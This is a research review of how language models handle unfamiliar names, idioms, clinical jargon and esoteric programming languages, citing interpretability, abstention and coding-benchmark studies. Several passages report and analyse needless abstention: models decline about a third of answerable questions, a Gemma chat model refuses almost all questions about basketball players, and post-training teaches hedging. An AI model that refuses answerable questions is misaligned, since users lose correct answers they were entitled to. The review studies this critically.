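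They then set the unknown-entity feature to about the 95th percentile of its values on ordinary prompts, only at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting the feature at the same token to the far higher value that steering produces raised abstention by 12 points. The original steering had raised it by 46 points, and the extra 34 points probably came from also changing every later token in the prompt.

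Che and Li tested the known-entity feature on 500 entities that each have a common name and a rare one. For example, "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" are about the same video game. The model's answers were 11.2 points more accurate with the common name. Copying the whole internal state at the last token of the common name into the prompt with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the value of the known-entity feature changed it by −0.2 points. That state therefore carries the useful information, but the feature accounts for practically none of it.

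Their main tests swap values between matched questions, one about an unknown entity and one about a known entity of the same type:

- In installation, they copy the feature's value from the unknown-entity prompt into the known-entity prompt. If the feature is enough to cause abstention, the model should now abstain about the known entity as often as it does about the unknown one.
- Removal goes the other way, from the known-entity prompt into the unknown-entity prompt. If the model depends on the feature, it should stop abstaining.
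- In rescue, they edit an earlier part of the model so that both the feature and the abstention change. They then restore only the feature. Any abstention that returns must have depended on it.

Each result is a fraction, where 1 means the full effect and 0 means none. For installation and removal, the full effect is the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question. For rescue, it is the change the earlier edit caused.

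| What Che and Li changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Gemma, average difference | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Llama, average difference | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Subject–verb agreement features | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The four results for the published features are small, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Gemma abstained on 41 more questions about the 148 unknown entities than about their known matches, so a fraction of 0.12 is a net change of about five questions. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

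The last row, included for comparison, covers 147 features that help a very small model choose between "is" and "are". Its high fractions show that the tests can detect a mechanism the model relies on.

Che and Li also tested whether the weak results come from how the autoencoder divides up the internal state (the "average difference" rows). They replaced the single feature with the direction from the average state for known entities to the average state for unknown ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the value along this direction produced nearly all of the natural abstention, but removing it had little effect. One possible explanation is that other parts of the model carry the same information, so deleting one copy changes little. In Gemma, removal had a fairly large effect and installation had a small one.

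There is still good evidence that models represent familiarity in some form, but these results weaken the more specific claim that Gemma's two published features are the main cause of its abstentions. In Brzezinka's own steering experiment, adding a familiarity direction at one layer of Gemma-4-12B moved abstention from 24% to 100% on well-known names and from 73% to zero on unknown names. This shows that the direction can control abstention, but not how much the model uses it on ordinary prompts.

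### The commit–abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, started from the output instead. Just before a model writes its answer, it has a score, or logit, for every possible first token. They collected the tokens that begin phrases such as "Insufficient evidence" into an abstention set A, and put all other tokens into a commitment set C. The commit–abstain margin for a prompt x is

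Δ(x) = (highest logit of any token in C) − (highest logit of any token in A).

A margin of zero or more means the model favours answering, and a negative margin means it favours abstaining. The sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

They tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets that contain unanswerable questions, but none of the datasets specifically tests unfamiliar names. One has open-domain questions with no definite answer. Another pairs questions with passages that do not contain the answer. The third has multi-step questions, and its builders removed a document needed to answer them. A question can be unanswerable in these ways even if every name in it is famous, so it is still unknown whether the findings carry over to obscure names.

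The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models were responding to signs of unanswerability. The response was too weak for them to abstain on 27% of the unanswerable questions, where the margin still favoured answering. This rate ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Because the logits depend on a sum of contributions from the model's components, Nguyen and colleagues could identify which components push the margin up or down. They found a small group in each model, typically about 5% of all components. The ones that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, while the ones that promote abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the lead that answering has gained.

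Some of the evidence for this account comes from multiplying the output of these components, by as much as 1,000 in some runs. No ordinary prompt produces such values, so this evidence is open to the same objection as strong steering.

The practical result avoids that objection because it only involves reading the components. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a question was answerable from the components' contributions. Its average accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 69.2% when using the sign of the margin, a gain of 12.2 percentage points. A network that read randomly chosen components from outside the group did no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered. However, HaMI, an existing detector trained on the same data but using more of the model's internal state, averaged about 79%. Much of the gain therefore seems available to any well-trained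 detector with access to the model's internals. On two datasets not used in training, the network's average gain over the margin fell to 6.9 points.

### The cost of abstaining too often

The ten models originally favoured abstaining on 32% of the questions they had enough information to answer. Adding Nguyen and colleagues' network reduced that to 12.7%. If the test sets were split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions, as the baseline figures imply, the models with the network would still have answered about a quarter of the unanswerable ones, and most of the network's benefit would have come from preventing needless abstentions.

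When Nguyen and colleagues moderately strengthened the components that promote abstention, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the components that promote answering had the opposite effect. Making a model more cautious is therefore not enough to reduce both errors. The model has to get better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

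Other models also abstain when they probably should not. Gemma-4-12B abstained 24% of the time on well-known Polish names, and Ferrando and colleagues had to leave basketball players out of one experiment because a small Gemma chat model declined almost every question about them. Badhe and colleagues point to post-training as a cause. When training penalises wrong answers, a model can learn to hedge on any obscure question, including those it could have answered. People who ask about obscure subjects then don't get correct answers that the model had learned.

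How much caution is right depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected value of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when

p > c / (1 + c).

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the penalty for errors, so one fixed threshold can't suit both a pub quiz and a hospital. With no penalty, c is 0 and the model should always guess. If the penalty equals the gain from a correct answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is nine times the gain, as it might be for the dose of an unfamiliar drug, the threshold is 90%.

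Benchmark scoring rules set such a threshold, even if it is unstated. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask for three facts about an entity. They give one point for each correct fact, one point for an abstention and none for describing the wrong thing. A model therefore gains by answering only when it expects to get more than one of the three facts right. A model that declined every question would get a third of the available points before any adjustment for difficulty.

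The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate rewards constant abstention even more, since a model that never attempted a question would score a perfect 0%. A declined question counts the same whether or not the model could have answered it correctly. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% shows that it seldom guesses wrongly, but we would also need its accuracy to estimate how many correct answers it might be withholding.

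## Idioms, slang and specialist jargon

Idioms, slang and jargon are easy to misread because they mostly consist of familiar words with less familiar meanings, whereas a rare name is usually a rare string of letters too. A model has probably seen "MS" far more often in text about multiple sclerosis than in text about heart valves, where it can mean mitral stenosis. The typical mistake is to choose the more common meaning.

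Context should be able to override that tendency, and Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence it takes. For two possible meanings, A and B,

odds of A over B = (how many times commoner A is) × (how many times likelier the context is if A is meant).

A language model doesn't necessarily calculate anything like this, but the formula separates two sources of error. The model may have learned how common each meaning is from the wrong kind of text, or it may give the context too little weight.

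### An idiom and an abbreviation

"Kick the bucket" is non-compositional, meaning that "die" can't be worked out from the meanings of its words. Suppose 19 out of 20 uses in the training text mean "die". In "The farmer kicked the bucket and milk ran across the floor", the spilt milk might be 200 times more likely if the bucket is real. The odds are then about 10 to 1 in favour of the literal reading. A model that treated the milk as only ten times more likely would still give the idiomatic reading a higher probability.

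Context can also mislead. In "The old farmer kicked the bucket in the milking shed, and for two days nobody fed the cows", the shed suggests a real bucket, but the farmer probably died, since nobody fed the cows.

In a clinical note, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. A dose after the letters suggests morphine, and a mention of a heart murmur suggests mitral stenosis. The note's general topic is a less reliable clue, because the same note can use "MS" in two senses, as in "History of MS, on ocrelizumab. Echo shows no MS." Ocrelizumab treats multiple sclerosis and an echo is a heart scan, so the first "MS" means multiple sclerosis and the second means mitral stenosis. A model that chose one meaning for the whole note would misread at least one of them.

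The likely meaning of an abbreviation also depends on the setting. Suppose "MS" means multiple sclerosis 15 times as often as mitral stenosis on the web, but mitral stenosis 10 times as often as multiple sclerosis in a heart clinic's notes. If the clues in a note favour mitral stenosis by 5 to 1, a model relying on web frequencies would still favour multiple sclerosis by 3 to 1, while a reader who knew the clinic would favour mitral stenosis by 50 to 1.

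These cases are not all the same kind of shift:

| Case | What changes | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rare idiom or newly coined word | How often the input occurs | Covariate |
| Common idiom used literally | How often the phrase occurs in such a context | Covariate |
| Old word with a new slang sense | The correct reading of the same input | Concept |
| "MS" in a short fragment | How likely each reading is for the same fragment | Concept, but covariate if the input identifies the clinic |
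| Brand name in place of a generic drug name | The name, but not the correct answer | Covariate |

### Memorised idioms and inferred ones

Models seem to process idioms partly as units. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) found attention heads that are frequently active across different idioms, and also found that earlier processing strengthened the attention between an idiom's words. This resembles the way early layers assemble a film title before later layers retrieve facts about it.

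If a model has not memorised an idiom, it has to infer the meaning from the words and the context. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, tried to separate recall from inference using 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. First, they counted an idiom as memorised if a model could supply its last word, such as "lining" after "every cloud has a silver".

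In a zero-shot test, the model then chose the idiom's meaning from five options. Two wrong options came from idioms with similar wording and two from idioms with similar meanings. Each question appeared three times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and the model had to get all three right. Independent random guesses would succeed less than 1% of the time.

| Model and language | Memorised idioms | Other idioms |
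|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 83.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o, Turkish | 85.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, English | 93.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Turkish | 54.4% | 44.4% |

All four models did better on memorised idioms in all six languages, but they also did far better than chance on the rest. They seem to have inferred the meanings of those other idioms, though they probably recalled some that the completion test missed. An open model passed this test if the right word began with one of its five most likely next tokens, while GPT-4o had to produce the word in one of five attempts. By this measure, GPT-4o had memorised only 67% of the English idioms, fewer than any other model, even though it explained English idioms best. The idioms it failed to complete therefore probably include many it knew.

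A model can also learn an idiom's wording without learning its meaning, because the texts it learns from may never explain the idiom. Aya-Expanse-32B, a multilingual model, completed 93% of the Chinese idioms suitable for the completion test but chose the right meaning for only 75% of the full Chinese set.

Kim and colleagues also had each model rate, from 1 to 5, how far an idiom's meaning could be predicted from its words. In every language, the models gave higher ratings to idioms they had interpreted correctly. Qwen2.5-32B gave an average of 2.40 to the English idioms it got right and 1.68 to those it got wrong. This fits the idea that models work out the more transparent idioms from their words. However, the models saw the meanings before they rated the idioms, and an idiom can look transparent once you know what it means.

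Adding an example sentence improved every model's accuracy. Telling Qwen2.5-32B to reason step by step lowered its scores in English, German, Chinese and Arabic but raised them in Korean and Turkish. QwQ-32B, a version of the same model trained for reasoning, did best in all six languages when it was allowed to reason. The effect of brief prompted reasoning may therefore be a poor predictor of how well reasoning models handle idioms.

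### When the literal reading is the rare one

A well-known idiom is usually meant figuratively, so a literal use is the harder test. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) put 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects other than English into sentences and short conversations. Most idioms appeared in both a figurative and a literal version. For each version, a model chose among the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers. The test was zero-shot, and chance accuracy was 25%.

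The high-resource languages in this table are Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and the low-resource group has 12 languages and dialects, including Yoruba, Tamil and Kazakh:

| Model | High-resource, figurative | High-resource, literal | Low-resource, figurative | Low-resource, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 35.2% | 86.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 40.2% | 94.8% | 52.9% |
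| Gemma-3 27B | 96.9% | 43.8% | 76.4% | 53.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4% | 67.0% | 35.7% | 60.1% |

GPT-5.2 was better at literal uses of idioms in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. One possible reason is that those idioms appeared less often in its training data, so it was less biased toward the figurative meaning. The languages also differ in how many of their idioms have a plausible literal use, so this comparison is only suggestive.

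Almheiri and colleagues measured the models' default readings by asking what each idiom meant without any context. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the figurative meaning by 79 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 55, while Mixtral had almost no preference. Mixtral was also the best at literal uses. Defaulting to the figurative meaning is sensible when there is no context, but the stronger models often did so even when the context supported the literal meaning.

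The test could exaggerate the problem because its answer options were written for the conversations and then reused for the sentences, where the literal option sometimes fits badly. But in the high-resource languages, GPT-5.2 scored 67% on conversations and 65% on sentences, so the mismatch explains little of its 62-point gap between figurative and literal uses.

Another possibility is that the models misunderstood the task. "What does the phrase mean?" can be read as a request for the dictionary meaning, even after a sentence that uses the phrase literally. Native speakers answered the same kind of question and averaged 94% on a sample from nine languages, compared with 81% for the best proprietary model in each language. In Russian the figures were 99% and 65%. So people generally understood that the question was about the phrase in context. The models may have been able to recognise the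 literal use but answered a different question, which would be a milder failure but equally inconvenient for a user.

The leading models had much less trouble with recall. When asked for the figurative meaning without context, GPT-5.2 was right 98% of the time in high-resource languages and 84% in low-resource ones. Adding a sentence or conversation and an English definition to the prompt raised the low-resource figure to 96%, but that version tests the model's ability to match a definition across languages more than its ability to infer one.

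### Invented and translated idioms

A model cannot have memorized the meaning of a newly invented idiom. In April 2025, users discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the automated answers above its search results, would explain sayings that did not exist. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* gives the example "You can't lick a badger twice", which the system took to mean that you can't trick someone a second time. According to a WIRED article that Zwicky (2025) quotes in *Hallucinated proverbs*, the system would also confirm that such a phrase was a real saying and explain its origin.

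The interpretation of the badger saying is quite good, and a person who heard it in conversation might guess the same meaning. The error was presenting the phrase as an established saying. An invented proverb may also be harder for a model to recognize as unfamiliar than an invented surname, because the proverb is made of common words.

In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for this failure in Persian. They wrote 200 fake idioms and proverbs, some by changing a key word in a real expression and others by imitating the structure of Persian proverbs. GPT-4.1 was relatively good at rejecting the fakes, but most of the models struggled to tell them from real expressions.

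Each fake idiom appeared with two questions, "Is this fake?" and "Is this real?", which catches a model that tends to say yes. However, all 200 expressions in this part were fake, so a model that rejected every Persian idiom would get a perfect score. The result needs to be read alongside the tests that ask for real idioms.

In one of those tests, models received a definition and had to supply the matching idiom. When the definition described someone who considers themselves superior, the expected answer was a Persian phrase about a specially spun thread, but one model invented "a mouse in a haystack". In another test, models had to replace an English idiom with a Persian one of the same meaning, and they frequently translated it word for word or invented a phrase. Translating an idiom is harder than explaining it because a model can understand the English idiom without knowing the Persian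 equivalent.

### Slang and new words

New words are difficult to test because they don't stay new. *NEO-BENCH* (2024), an early benchmark for them, drew on data from Google Trends and Urban Dictionary and used human translations of reference sentences. A model trained in 2026 may well have read pages that explain those words, so a high score today could reflect recall. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) covers newer Chinese expressions, but it also takes them from public websites, including the fan encyclopedia Moegirlpedia, so it will probably develop the same problem. A fair rerun would have to compare the date each word first appeared with the model's training cutoff.

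Benchmarks of this kind also mix coined words with old words in new senses. To interpret a coined word, the model has to use the context or the parts of the word. But the old meaning of a familiar word may fit the sentence well enough that the model misses the new one. Average accuracy on "new words" doesn't show which type is harder for a model.

Researchers can avoid the dating problem by inventing expressions. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) defined ten of them in the prompt, with an example of each, and tested whether GPT-4o could interpret new uses. For instance, "to wink at Pringles" meant to indulge briefly in something fun, and GPT-4o had to explain "I'm so stressed, I need to wink at a lot more than Pringles." It interpreted all ten expressions correctly. The definitions gave it much of the meaning, but it still had to adapt them to altered wording.

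On ten harder questions that combined several invented expressions, GPT-4o got seven right and o1, an early reasoning model, got six. With so few questions, a difference of one doesn't show that either model is better. The grading was also subjective. On one question, GPT-4o and two of the three human participants chose the same option, but the graders accepted the people's explanations and rejected GPT-4o's. Two of the three participants also co-wrote the study.

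### Brand names, generic names and medical exams

Drug names allow a cleaner test than slang because one medicine can have both a common name and a rare one. An exam question about metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, has the same correct answer if it uses the brand name Lopressor. If a model answers one version correctly and the other incorrectly, the name must be the cause. Che and Li use this design to compare common and rare names for the same entity.

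A drop after such a swap would not always mean that the model had failed to connect the two names, because generic names often contain a clue that brand names lack. The ending "-olol" marks metoprolol as a beta blocker, so a model could answer some questions about an unfamiliar "-olol" drug from its ending alone. Transparent idioms contain similar clues to their meaning, while brand names are as opaque as "kick the bucket". A good test would swap names in both directions and include questions that the ending doesn't help with.

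### Questions about medicine and law

Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, trained question-answering models on SQuAD, a set of general questions about Wikipedia passages, and then tested them on specialist documents. They call this zero-shot because the models had no training on the specialist sets. The task was to copy the answer from a passage. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that it found:

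| Subject of the test | Average length of correct answer | BERT | RoBERTa | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | 19 characters | 88% | 90% | 76% |
| Film plots | 14 characters | 69% | 74% | 57% |
| COVID-19 research | 93 characters | 42% | 40% | 38% |
| Contracts | 120 characters | 15% | 8% | 17% |
| Technical support | 157 characters | 9% | 6% | 15% |

Much of the decline in scores could come from the length of the answers rather than the specialist vocabulary. RoBERTa had learned to give short answers, averaging 20 characters on contracts. Even if a 20-character answer lay entirely inside a correct answer of 120 characters, its F1 would be only about 29%. The specialist tests also have a different convention for how much text counts as a complete answer, so this is not a pure case of covariate shift.

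BiDAF, an older and smaller model, did best on contracts and technical support. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to its longer answers, which averaged 5,261 characters on contracts. This explanation is doubtful because an answer of that length would have an F1 below 5% even if it contained the whole correct answer. BiDAF's score probably came from questions where its answers were shorter.

All three models date from before 2020, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model reads a contract. The lesson about answer length still applies, because a model can understand a document but lose points for giving its answer in the wrong form.

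### Telling specialist senses apart

Sengupta and colleagues examined vocabulary more directly by measuring whether models represent different senses of a word differently. They took words such as "party" (a side in a contract or a celebration) and collected ten passages for each sense. They then compared the model's internal representations of the word using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. A model that separates the senses should show higher similarity within a sense than between senses. The results for "Java" were:

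| Model | Between software passages | Between coffee passages | Software compared with coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Mistral | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Falcon | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

BERT separates the two clearly, while Falcon appears to represent them almost identically. Falcon's similarities never fell below 0.97 for any word in the specialist tests. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that Falcon's tokeniser may be the cause, because RoBERTa splits text the same way and also had high similarities. But they chose words already in the models' vocabularies, which should not have been split, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

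The similarities also don't show that Falcon confuses the software and coffee senses of "Java". If all of a model's representations share a large common component, every similarity will be close to 1, and the small remaining differences may still separate the senses perfectly. Falcon, Gemma and Mistral also process text from left to right, so their representation of "Java" can't include a clue that comes after it, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides. Asking the models which sense a passage uses, or training a probe on their representations, would be more informative.

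### Sentence patterns as a clue to the subject

Specialist writing has its own grammar as well as its own vocabulary. *Adapting Event Extractors to Medical Data* (Naik, Lehman and Rosé, 2020) compared news articles with two kinds of medical text. Clinical notes differed from news more in technical vocabulary, while doctor-patient conversations differed more in grammar, with many repetitions and interruptions.

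An unfamiliar sentence pattern can cause errors even when the model knows every word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn to associate a sentence's pattern (its sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech) with a subject area. In their best-known example, a model may still answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because the nonsense has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

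To study this under controlled conditions, they gave three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, further training on 21,606 statements linking pairs of entities, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The wording was neutral, saying only that the two entities were associated, so it gave no hint of the subject. They then tested whether the model could complete a pair when the prompt used the usual pattern for its subject or a pattern from another subject. These are the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, with simplified examples:

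| Change to the prompt | Example | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy on prompts with random words was low, so the Paris example is possible but not typical. The drop from 94% to 40% is more important. The model was given the same entities and an equivalent statement, but an unexpected sentence pattern made it fail on most of the pairs. It had not simply memorised that Paris goes with France, because then the pattern would have made little difference. Accuracy fell by 41 and 51 points in the two smaller models.

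The antonym result suggests that the model made little use of the prompt's information about the two entities. This is less surprising than it looks, because the associated entity was always the correct response in training.

This experiment shows that a model can learn the shortcut when its training data strictly pair each subject with one pattern. Ordinary training data are more varied, so Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on prompts from a public collection of instruction data, including a task that involves judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. When the prompts contained synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy dropped from 85% on "in-domain" patterns to 48% on "cross-domain" patterns, and GPT-4o's dropped from 69% to 36%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

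The way Shaib and colleagues sorted the prompts weakens this second result. They counted a pattern as in-domain for a tweet if the model had answered the original prompt correctly, and as cross-domain if it had not. Rewordings of a prompt the model got right will usually be easier than rewordings of one it got wrong, whatever the reason, so some drop was likely even without any link between patterns and subjects. Shaib and colleagues also describe the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because they could not confirm that those models had trained on this collection. They tested no reasoning models.

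The controlled experiment implies that a model may not be able to fully use what it learned in one style of sentence when the input is in another. A model that learned about a disease from encyclopedia articles could answer a textbook question correctly but get it wrong when it is phrased like a clipped line from a ward note. A user can check for this by asking the same thing in a full sentence. If the answer changes, the problem was probably the style rather than missing knowledge. Developers can reduce the risk by including several sentence styles for each subject in the training data, which is different from adding more specialist terms.

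### Training on specialist text

Developers can also continue a model's pretraining on text from the specialist field. Naik and colleagues tried this with BERT on the task of finding words that refer to events, such as "diagnosed". They had labelled news articles but no labelled medical text for training. They first trained BERT to predict missing words in an equal mix of news and unlabelled medical sentences, then trained it on the labelled news. The resulting model did better on both clinical notes and conversations than one trained without the medical sentences.

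Weighting the training examples by language-model likelihood scores, a method related to importance weighting, also helped on both kinds of text. The best methods reached F1 scores of 70.0% on notes and 72.9% on conversations.

The correct labels had changed as well as the text, although Naik and colleagues describe the problem as covariate shift. Their medical test data counted long-term illnesses as events, as in "a long history of COPD" (a lung disease), while the guidelines behind the news labels often excluded them. More medical text can teach a model what COPD is, but not that the new guidelines count it as an event.

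Specialist pretraining may also narrow how a model interprets a word. In Sengupta and colleagues' test, the similarity between the biological sense of "host" and its other sense was 0.42 for BERT but 0.76 for BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical papers. Within each sense, BERT's similarities were 0.81 and 0.61, and BioBERT's were 0.87 and 0.84. BioBERT therefore separated the two senses less clearly, perhaps because "host" nearly always means an organism in its training text. This could cause problems in a hospital, where a note might use both senses, even if it is harmless in a laboratory. The evidence is thin because it rests on ten passages per sense and has the same weakness as the Falcon result.

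The case for specialist pretraining was stronger when general models were small. Sengupta and colleagues point to a scientific corpus of 66 billion tokens, which is about 3% of the 2 trillion used for Llama 2 and about 1% of the pretraining data for Olmo 3. A large general corpus probably already includes much of the public text in medicine and law. Further training on that text mainly gives it more weight, which can still help with rare terms. Bielik-11B does better on Polish names than a larger multilingual model, which shows how much a change in the training mix can matter.

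Private text may contain terms that have never appeared on the web, such as a hospital's own abbreviations. Training on the hospital's notes would then add inputs that the general model has never seen. The hospital would need permission to use the notes and would have to repeat the training whenever it changed models, whereas it could put a list of abbreviations in the prompt straight away. None of these experiments compares a specialist model with a leading general model from 2026, so they can't show whether the extra training would still be worthwhile.

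## Unfamiliar programming languages and code

Code allows a cleaner test of unfamiliarity than idioms or clinical notes. A researcher can set the same problem in a common programming language and in a rare one, then run each program to see whether it works. Here are two programs that print the letter A, one in Python and one in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands:

```
print("A")
```

```
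++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells that all start at zero, and a pointer marks the current cell. The first eight plus signs set the first cell to 8. The commands in brackets then repeat until that cell is back at zero. Each pass moves right, adds 8 to the second cell, moves left and subtracts 1 from the first. After eight passes, the second cell holds 64. The program then moves to the second cell, adds 1 and prints the character with code 65, which is A.

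Asking for Brainfuck instead of Python is a covariate shift, because such requests are rare in training data but what counts as a correct program hasn't changed. The request can be in plain English. Most of the unfamiliar text is the program, which the model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for predicting the next.

### EsoLang-Bench

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and gave them to five models: GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. The problems come in four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program counted as correct only if its output was exactly right on all six test inputs.

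The models had to solve the problems in five esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. All five are Turing-complete, so in principle they can express any algorithm that Python can.

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged GitHub repositories | Best score, no solved examples | Best score, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% | 100% |
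| Brainfuck | A string of eight symbols | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | A grid that the program moves around in four directions | 86 | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Nested functions with no variables | 25 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, while Kimi and Qwen missed one in each language, so the problems themselves were easy for these models. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* compared scores in esoteric languages with results of 85–95% on standard benchmarks, which contain different problems. Running the same problems in Python makes the comparison much stronger.

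The highest score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine of 80 problems. GPT-5.4 achieved it in Befunge-98 when it could revise each program up to five times after seeing the test inputs, the expected outputs and its program's output. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in any of the five languages.

Scores stayed low even with repeated attempts. With eight attempts per problem and no feedback, GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of the Befunge-98 problems at least once, compared with 5.0% for one attempt in the same test.

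In this study, the "zero-shot" prompt for each language included roughly 80 to 140 lines of documentation, covering the full set of instructions, the syntax rules, common mistakes and some short sample programs. The models still could not write working programs.

Sharma and Chopra then added three solved problems to the prompt and reported an average gain of 0.8 percentage points. The p-value was 0.505, so a difference this large would be unsurprising even if the examples did nothing. The 0.8 figure appears to come from the best score in each language. Across all models and languages, the published scores give 26 successes in 2,000 attempts without examples and 31 in 2,000 with them, a gain of 0.25 percentage points.

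The examples also have the same labels as three of the 80 test problems, although Sharma and Chopra say they did not reveal solutions to test problems. If the labels are right, a model could have scored 3.75% by copying the examples, but only five of the 25 combinations of model and language scored that high.

Examples have helped more in other rare languages. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, researchers checked a model's solutions by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts. Accuracy rose from 17% to 31% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy. Sharma and Chopra attribute the contrast to how closely Pyth and Minipy resemble Python.

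### Syntax failures and logic failures

A program can fail because the interpreter, the software that runs it, can't parse the code. This is a syntax failure. In a logic failure, the program runs to the end but gives the wrong output. Sharma and Chopra found that GPT-5.4's failures differed sharply between languages:

- In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of programs failed before they could start. In Shakespeare, for example, the model had characters speak before introducing them.
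- In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% failed this way, while 35–60% ran and gave the wrong output. The model often chose a suitable algorithm but lost track of details, such as which cell the pointer was on.

Sharma and Chopra interpret this as an effect of scarce training data. In their view, the models have seen enough Brainfuck and Befunge-98 to write valid code but not enough to write correct code, and they have not learned even the syntax of the other three languages.

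Their own repository counts don't quite fit this explanation, because Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98. The strictness of each language's grammar probably matters too. Most arrangements of English words are not valid Shakespeare programs, but any string of Brainfuck commands will parse as long as the brackets match. A model that barely knows Brainfuck can therefore still produce programs that run, so a low rate of syntax failures is weak evidence that a model knows a language.

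None of the models' Whitespace programs parsed. The models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and Chopra describe the language as ignoring visible characters, but they say their interpreter rejected those characters. A strict interpreter would have given the programs a score of zero because of the added text alone. A lenient one might not have helped much, because the spaces between the English words would count as instructions.

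The tokeniser does not seem to be at fault. Sharma and Chopra checked that current tokenisers have separate tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks and can reproduce a working Whitespace program exactly.

### The same languages with tools

In June 2026, three months after the first version of EsoLang-Bench, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported very different scores in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They tested coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them edit files and run commands, on the same 80 problems in four of the languages. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

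Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs on its own test inputs any number of times. It then had three chances to submit a program for each problem, without seeing the inputs or expected outputs of the six hidden tests. The prompt included a reference card for the language but no solved problems.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
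|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. In the earlier study, it had never solved more than nine of 80 in any of these languages. Its low scores on EsoLang-Bench, where it had at most a few attempts and no tools of its own, therefore greatly understate what it could do.

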